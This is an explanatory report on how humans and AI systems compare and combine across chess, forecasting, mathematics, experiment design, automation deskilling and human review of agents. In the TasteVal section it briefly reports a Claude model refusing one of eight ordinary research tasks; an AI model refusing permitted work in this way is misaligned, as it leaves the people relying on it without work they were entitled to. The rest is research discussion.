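Also in 2014, the engine Stockfish beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 3–1. Nakamura had help from Rybka, an older engine, in two of the games and started a pawn ahead in the other two. His skill didn't make up for the weaker engine, but the match didn't test whether Nakamura and Stockfish together would have beaten Stockfish alone.

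*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch) compared results from human, human-computer and engine chess tournaments. Skill at ordinary chess didn't help people in human-computer chess and may even have hurt them. People apparently contributed skill in using engines.

People probably stopped adding strength to a chess engine's play during the 2010s, though the evidence doesn't establish an exact date. By 2017, even designing an engine required little human chess knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish in a match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

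The best chess engines now have Elo ratings of around 3600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of a point per game. Engine and human ratings aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 700 points would mean an expected score of less than 2%.

A much weaker player could still help by knowing something that the engine's evaluation misses. For example, engines used to incorrectly evaluate fortresses, which are blocked positions where the side that is behind can hold out indefinitely. As engines improve, such cases become rarer and harder for a person to spot. It is hard to tell whether people still add strength in correspondence chess, where players have days per move and may use engines, because nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been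 a draw.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting reached this stage much later. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots answer about fifty questions on matters such as elections and wars. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, with people second and third. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won.

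Luck can greatly affect results based on only fifty questions. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
| --- | --- |
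| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, on questions from May to August, was a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots did far worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

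Not everyone accepts that AI has caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark, concluded in July that AI models were probably level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that language models hadn't equalled its forecasters in client work. The company has an obvious interest in the answer and calls its own sample small. It also cited the professionals' lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since almost disappeared. Its better argument is that contest questions are short-term, so the 2026 results don't show how well AI can forecast events in 2040.

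None of these contests scored people and bots together, but two older experiments did something similar. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues found that people given an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 23% more accurate than those of a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no direct forecasting help. This gain, a case of augmentation, was about as large when the researchers designed the assistant to give poor advice.

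*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, tested two ways of combining human and AI forecasts. Showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast made them 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and AI forecasts did better still. People had information that the models lacked, and the models used it imperfectly, which is the behavioural penalty with the roles of human and AI reversed.

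Those models are long out of date, but averaging should be most useful when forecasters are tied. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error (1 + r)/2 times that of either one. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut the error by 10%. So the summer tie doesn't show that professionals have become unnecessary. Finding out would require scoring the combined forecasts of professionals and bots, and the gain could be small, because those who read the same news may make nearly the same mistakes.

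### Three degrees of human involvement in mathematics

In 2026, AI produced major results in mathematics with very different amounts of human guidance. Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's October results | Navier–Stokes problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the problem | Levent Alpöge | OpenAI, which posed about 4,000 | OpenAI |
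| Supplied the approach | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | The model, mostly from a single prompt | OpenAI's agents, but this is disputed |
| Worked out the proof | Mostly Claude | Mostly one agent per result | About 10,000 agents in 88 hours |
| Checked it | Lean, with checks by several outside groups | Lean for 42% | Lean |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had planned since student days to work on it. After finding that two different ideas worked together in a simpler setting, Alpöge guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Claude then supplied much of the rest, including a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By the end, Claude was using mathematics in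 which Alpöge had little expertise, and Alpöge released the proof on 20 November before mastering all of it.

OpenAI's release of 6 October involved much less guidance. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. The model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each problem with a result took about 32 hours, or $1,000 to $11,000, which is still very cheap for an open problem in mathematics.

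But "a single prompt" could mean one sentence or a page of hints. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, as Leech and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't tell how much direction most of the prompts contained.

One October result is tempting to compare with the Riemann hypothesis, because both concern the same function. The October result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, that is a billion times smaller, about 10^12 instead of 10^21. So the guided proof, which came six weeks later, went much further than the more automated one.

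This is weak evidence that guidance helped. The companies used different models, and OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure. Alpöge also benefited from OpenAI's earlier work, having recognised that one of its arguments used a known method with an ingredient missing. A fair comparison would give Claude the Riemann hypothesis with and without Alpöge's ideas.

### Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

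OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. If all 10,000 of its agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used about a century of agent time in total.

The dispute is about where the approach came from. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their research, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months couldn't have influenced the model.

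This affects how much was automated, as well as who deserves credit. If OpenAI's agents found the approach themselves, they automated nearly everything except the choice of problem. If a person pointed them towards it, they automated only the work of carrying it out, which is still impressive. Even learning that experts think a method promising could save a lot of searching, and readers can't tell from the proof whether the agents had such a hint.

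The October papers also rely on earlier human work, though in this case nobody doubts that the model had access to it. The paper on the primes describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI has promised to improve the citations in future releases. An AI working from a single prompt still draws on generations of published mathematics, as a human mathematician does.

### What a computer check leaves to people

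The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein explains how to check a proof that long in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computers did most of the checking. They compiled all 175,187 files, listed the assumptions behind the theorems, and ran the proof through two independently written checkers. All the checks succeeded within a day of the announcement.

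Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein also set out the five main theorems and explained why they match. This part is short enough for a person to check. The formal statement of the October result on the primes, for example, is nine lines long. Human checking therefore grows with the number of theorems but doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof. Four days after OpenAI released its hundreds of papers, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

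### Designing experiments

Mathematicians can test an idea by trying to prove it, but AI researchers usually have to run an experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well people and AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They set eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting text to train a language model on. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent ran it for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

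Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much of it to reach the same score. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Its efficiency figure comes from seven tasks because it refused the eighth.

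This is a strong result for AI working alone, but there was no score for experts and AI working together. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. There are also signs that experts and AI had different strengths. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. An expert who only handled this step might have improved the model's work, or the model might just need an instruction to do it.

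The experts' advantage doesn't seem to have come from originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no truly new component in those or in the experts' submissions. Most of the better work in both groups combined known methods.

### Do checkable answers explain it?

A natural explanation for these results is that AI does best where the goal is clear and the answer can be checked. An AI can then use the check to practise, as AlphaZero did by playing itself, and it can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass. If a model fails on 91% of the problems it tries, a computer that can reject bad proofs helps a great deal, because a mathematician might otherwise spend a week reading one. Reproducing published numbers is also easy to check, and agents went from struggling with it to doing it well in about two years.

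Forecasting fits this explanation only partly. The goal is clear, and bots can practice on past questions, but nobody can check a forecast before the event, so a bot can't make a thousand forecasts about an election and submit only the correct one. Bots have still matched professionals, which shows that AI can match people without an immediate check. An immediate check may be necessary for a lead as large as the one in chess, but forecasting bots have improved so fast that it is too early to say.

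TasteVal allows a more direct test. Its tasks normally provide a fast, reliable score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid this score and how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are consistent with the explanation, but neither was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models because the experts could still see their scores. Experts would probably do worse without a score too, so the gap between people and AI might hardly change.

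Some judgements have no such score. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. This fits the idea that AI is weaker where answers are hard to check. However, the benchmark counts human opinion as correct, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

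That points to a weakness in the explanation, because it is much easier to show that AI has overtaken people when someone can check the answers. Chess has ratings, and Metaculus asks only questions that it can later settle. AI may also have overtaken people at some tasks without clear answers, but nobody would have a convincing way to show it. The pattern is probably real, but it is partly a result of which tasks people can measure.

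Checkable answers also aren't enough to make a person unnecessary. Anyone with a watch could have checked the dispatcher's route, and automated tests graded the freelance software jobs, but in both cases a person had facts that the machine lacked. In chess, by contrast, all the relevant information is on the board. A mathematical problem is fully stated, and a TasteVal task comes with its instructions and data. Forecasters work mostly from public news, which bots can also read.

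AI became so good at these tasks partly because their answers can be checked. A person has little to add because the AI already has all the relevant information, and in that situation the earlier model predicts that automation will eventually outperform people and AI working together.

Both conditions apply after someone has chosen the problem. TasteVal gave everyone the problem and didn't test whether it was worth working on. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they still have a lot to do to understand the Riemann proof. Two days after the proof was announced, Rubinstein's draft guide to it, written with help from three AI systems, was 265 pages long. The guide still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical language.

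## Losing the skill to step in

The operator of a chemical plant may have only minutes to take over from a control system that has failed, whereas mathematicians can take months to understand the Riemann proof because nobody needs them to take over from Claude halfway through. How well the operator does depends partly on how they have spent the previous few years, so the loss of skill caused by automation can stay hidden for a long time.

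### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem in a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which tend to be the easy ones. People keep whatever is left, usually watching the system and dealing with abnormal conditions.
2. The remaining cases are harder than average. If someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the usual actions may not work.
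3. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
4. The routine work was the practice. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

Automation therefore leaves people with a job they could do well only if they still ran the process by hand. Bainbridge added that the operators of the time had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

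Operators can also lose track of what the process is doing within a single shift. In manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that, however skilled they are.

Telling people to watch more carefully doesn't solve either problem. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the system no longer can.

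Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument and contains few measurements, but research on pilots supports the third step. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites work by Casner and colleagues showing that flying skills, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures, deteriorate when pilots rarely practise them.

### Taking over after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, then made the system fail so that people had to take over. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. They thought the most likely cause was that people were passively receiving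 answers instead of working them out. Players in the block-delivery game also felt less aware of what their partner was doing as it became more autonomous.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more at one of the four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or took over a later stage. For each outcome, they calculated a rank correlation, where +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation and −1 means it fell with every increase.

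| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. They found no level of automation below which routine performance improved without worse performance after a failure. But the correlations use only the order of the results, so they don't show whether a typical failure delayed someone by two seconds or ruined the task.

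The trade-off was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Suppose one control system reports that a cooling pipe has blocked, and another also chooses which valve to open. If both fail, operators of the first system will have had recent practice at choosing valves. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that making choices helps people keep track of what is happening. They recommend keeping people involved in some decisions and actions if takeovers are a serious concern.

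Across studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation deserves little confidence because, judging by the individual results, only two of the six studies measured performance after a takeover, and members of the same research team ran both.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. Only three of the 18 studies used experts, and most of the others used students. The experiments were also too short to show how years of automation affect a skill. They mostly measured the second loss, when a person no longer knows what is going on.

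### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a longer-term effect among working doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

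The study compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma or cancer |
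| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The main objection is that the study was observational, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the examinations took.

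The last row of the table adds to this doubt. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI may have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' performance, or fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas.

If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

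*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' skill over three years at one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. In examinations without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. This study was also observational, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the research team included developers of the AI.

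The adenoma rate may also not reflect how well doctors find cancer, which matters most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura and colleagues' data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths, or the patients in the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

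### Testing people after the AI is gone

Performance often drops when people lose a tool, but that doesn't prove they have lost a skill. A bookkeeper without a spreadsheet works more slowly but may be as good at bookkeeping as ever. Trattner therefore separates the immediate drop in performance when an AI is removed from the lasting effect of having used it. To measure the lasting effect, researchers need to test people later, without the AI and on new problems, and compare them with people who spent the same time some other way.

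Few experiments go that far. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 1,222 people. In the largest, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems while another group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
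| --- | --- | --- |
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI (everyone) | 71% | 10% |
| Had AI, mostly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

The 6-point difference in problems solved between the first two groups was statistically significant, but the difference in skipping wasn't. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the later problems, compared with 89% for those who hadn't, and the AI users also skipped significantly more.

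These results fit Bainbridge's fourth step, since people who asked for answers missed the practice that the others got. The results are weaker evidence that anyone lost a skill. People who asked for answers did worse than on their earlier test, but they had chosen to use the AI that way. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of them may have stopped trying. The test also came right after a session of about ten minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

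*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked the AI for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Their scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do alone, so an employer who sees only the assisted results could easily miss the problem.

Some studies find no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that participants kept some of the benefit of using AI after it was taken away, including a modest gain for less educated participants. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so remembering the AI's answer would have helped. Trattner also describes a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill.

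In the longest study in Trattner's review, Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that adopting AI raised the students' homework scores and lowered their closed-book exam scores. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, but the result matches a maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice work and worsened their later unaided work. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for people who are still learning than for experts. A trainee who relies on AI may never acquire the skill, which is what Bainbridge expected of later generations of operators.

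### When a lost skill matters

A lost skill may not matter much if the machine is reliable. Most people are probably worse at long division than clerks once were, but this rarely causes them problems because calculators almost never fail.

People made the same argument about the colonoscopy study. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summarised it as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and replied that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. The Polish figures don't support the argument, because doctors using AI found no more than they had before it was introduced. A conference paper by Butt and colleagues, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, supports it better. In that paper, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six months and three years after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. Other improvements in care may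 have contributed, but if AI caused much of the difference, patients gained a great deal even if their doctors got worse at working without it.

Whether a lost skill matters depends first on how often the system fails. Suppose operators have to take over from an old control system 12 times a year. They are in practice and handle 80% of these failures, which leaves 2.4 accidents a year. A new system fails only once in five years, but its operators are out of practice and handle 20% of failures. That leaves 0.16 accidents a year, so the plant is far safer even though its operators are much worse at taking over.

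The value of the skill depends on how much an accident costs. If training kept the new system's operators at 80%, accidents would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 a year. The training would be worth up to $1.2 million a year if each accident cost $10 million, but only up to $1,200 if each cost $10,000.

This calculation requires a known failure rate. The rate may not be known yet for a new AI system, and some failures are hard to see. If operators go a long time without taking over, the system could be reliable, or they could be missing its mistakes.

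Warning time matters as well, because even a very skilled person can't help if there is no time to act. Bainbridge matches the response to the speed of the failure:

| Situation | Suggested response |
| --- | --- |
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The failure becomes serious within seconds | Respond automatically. If no reliable response exists and the cost of failure is unacceptable, don't build the process |
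| There is slightly more time | Operators use responses they have practised thoroughly, and automation does whatever they can't do in time |
| The process can run for several minutes | Operators work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand |

Losing the skill to take over does little harm in the first two situations, because nobody would have used it. It does the most harm in the third, where people have time to act but not to relearn the skill. With much more warning, other people could step in. If a hospital's scan-reading AI failed, the hospital might send its scans to radiologists elsewhere, provided some had stayed in practice.

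### Keeping in practice

The simplest way to preserve a skill is to keep using it, so Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. Some operators would welcome this. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

The colonoscopy studies happen to test this idea, and their results conflict. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. At Okumura and colleagues' centre, half the rooms had no AI, and unaided detection did not fall. Neither study shows what would happen to doctors who used AI every time.

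Another approach is to change the help people get. In the maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had never had AI, though they had chosen to work that way. Trattner proposes testing a fact-checking tool that shows people the evidence and asks for their own judgement before giving its verdict. Asking people to judge first could lower performance in the short term, as it did on part of the test for doctors who had to answer before seeing GPT-4's analysis. People would also need to find out whether their judgements were right, as in the experiments on when to trust AI.

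People can train on simulators where hands-on practice is impractical or dangerous. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Bainbridge points out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice during ordinary work.

Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general problem-solving strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Drilling operators in written procedures won't prepare them for such faults, since operators are there partly to handle the cases that the procedures leave out.

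## Choosing how much autonomy to give an AI system

Keeping operators in practice costs money, and so does having a person check an AI's work. Whether a check is worth paying for depends on the step. An agent booking a trip can search for flights a hundred times without harm, but one wrong non-refundable ticket may cost $600. It makes little sense to give the agent the same autonomy for searching and buying.

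### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an AI gets a step right 90% of the time. Having a person review the result costs $20 and raises the success rate to 96%. Reviewing 100 cases costs $2,000 and prevents six failures, or about $333 per failure. Review saves money only if a failure costs more than that.

Now suppose the person reviews only a fifth of the cases, chosen well enough to capture five of the six percentage points. The average cost of review falls to $4 per case, and the break-even cost of a failure falls to $80 ($4 / 0.05). Reviewing the other four-fifths adds an average of $16 per case and prevents one more failure in 100, so it is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than $1,600 ($16 / 0.01).

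| Cost of a failure | Average cost per case, no review | Reviewing the chosen fifth | Reviewing everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $5 | $6.50 | $22 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $54 | $60 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $254 | $220 |

The saving comes entirely from choosing which cases to review. Reviewing a random fifth would capture only 1.2 points, and the break-even would still be $333. Choosing well is also difficult. For the saving to hold when the reviewer catches 60% of failures wherever they occur, the AI would have to fail on about 42% of the chosen cases and only about 2% of the rest.

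Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, express the same trade-off in a general formula:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a success, S the success rate, C_h the cost of involving people and C_e the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is the amount that maximizes U. The formula is hard to use because someone has to assign a value to a leaked medical record or a customer's lost trust.

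### Deferral

One way to choose the cases is to train the AI to pass some of them on, as in the proposals for dividing up breast scans. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed methods for this. Mozannar and Sontag's version works as follows:

1. Collect past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer.
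2. Use them to train a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the person.
3. For each new case, the rejector in effect compares the classifier's chance of being right with the person's.
4. If the person is at least as likely to be right, the person decides. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

The comparison can include the cost of asking a person. If the person's time costs $20 and a failure costs $333, asking is worthwhile only if the person is at least 6 percentage points more likely than the AI system to be right.

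An older method, rejection learning, passes a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is too low, regardless of how accurate the person is. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanoma without pigment. An AI that detects it poorly would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor detects it even less well, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty. Even a fairly confident AI should pass a case to the doctor if the doctor would almost certainly get it right.

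Madras and colleagues tested AI systems that can defer cases to a person, using criminal justice and health records and a second algorithm in place of the person. In one test, this simulated person had extra information but made many errors about one group, and was less accurate overall than the AI. Combining the two still gave the best results, because the AI learned to defer mostly on the other group. Mozannar and Sontag used real people's labels to simulate a typical person labelling small photographs. The simulated labeller alone was 95.2% accurate. When the AI labelled about half the images, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest, the combined accuracy was 96.3%. Real people might do worse if they saw only the cases an AI had deferred.

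*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later research that extends the method to several experts. But no version can use everything a person knows. An AI could learn from past cases that a dispatcher plans better routes in bad weather, but not that a bridge closed this morning.

### Can an AI predict its own failures?

An AI that overestimates every chance of success by 30 percentage points can still be useful, because a designer can subtract 30 from each estimate. But if an AI gives its successes and failures the same score, the scores don't help the designer choose what to review.

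*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in coding agents. Three models each attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. The AUC measures how well these estimates separate successes from failures, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

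| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Using scores like these to choose a fifth of the cases for review would be little better than choosing at random. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the share of failures that received an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45% across the three models. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad code, so it was no better at identifying the failures. The other two models seemed to improve at this, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

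These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge their work better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the even older GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks in the paper. A model's internal activity may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used internal activity to predict success more accurately than methods based on the model's output did, though only with fairly small models.

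Even an AI that can estimate its chance of being right needs a rule for when to hand a case to a person. If the person is always right, the AI should hand over when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review / cost of error). That threshold is 75% when an error costs four times as much as a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured when eight models handed over cases on tasks such as predicting loan approvals. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when its accuracy was about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design explained the differences. A company that switched models could therefore send its staff far more or far fewer cases without intending to.

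Instructions and training can correct much of this. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave GPT-5-mini the relative costs and let it reason for longer, it made the right choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. They also trained a small model to calculate the expected costs, and it then chose correctly almost every time. But the prompt included the model's likely accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

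An agent could also hand over a task partway through, once continuing looks worse than getting help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses this choice for an agent that can call on a stronger model. The main obstacle is again confident but wrong predictions.

### The user's role

A designer can fix the person's role in advance instead of leaving the choice to the AI. Feng and colleagues describe five such roles. The table shows how each would work for their example of a report on generative AI, and where each fits.

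| User's role | How the work goes | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent suggests searches or summarises articles on request | High-stakes expert work, or learning a skill |
| Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent is unreliable at some parts, or the user wants to do them |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to explore. The user can comment but can't take over | The agent needs the user's expertise or preferences |
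| Approver | The agent picks a format for the report and asks for a "yes" | Many small decisions with little at stake |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has only logs and an off-switch | A closed test environment, or work that users would make worse |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. It uses the same roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. The same traveller might be a consultant on the choice of flight, an approver of the payment and an observer of everything else.

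### Approval before irreversible actions

Human approval is most useful just before an agent takes an irreversible step, such as sending an email, rather than one it can redo, such as a search. In HAS-Bench, access to a simulated person reduced unauthorised actions more than it raised the success rate. Asking only before irreversible steps also reduces the number of requests, which matters because people stop reading them when there are too many.

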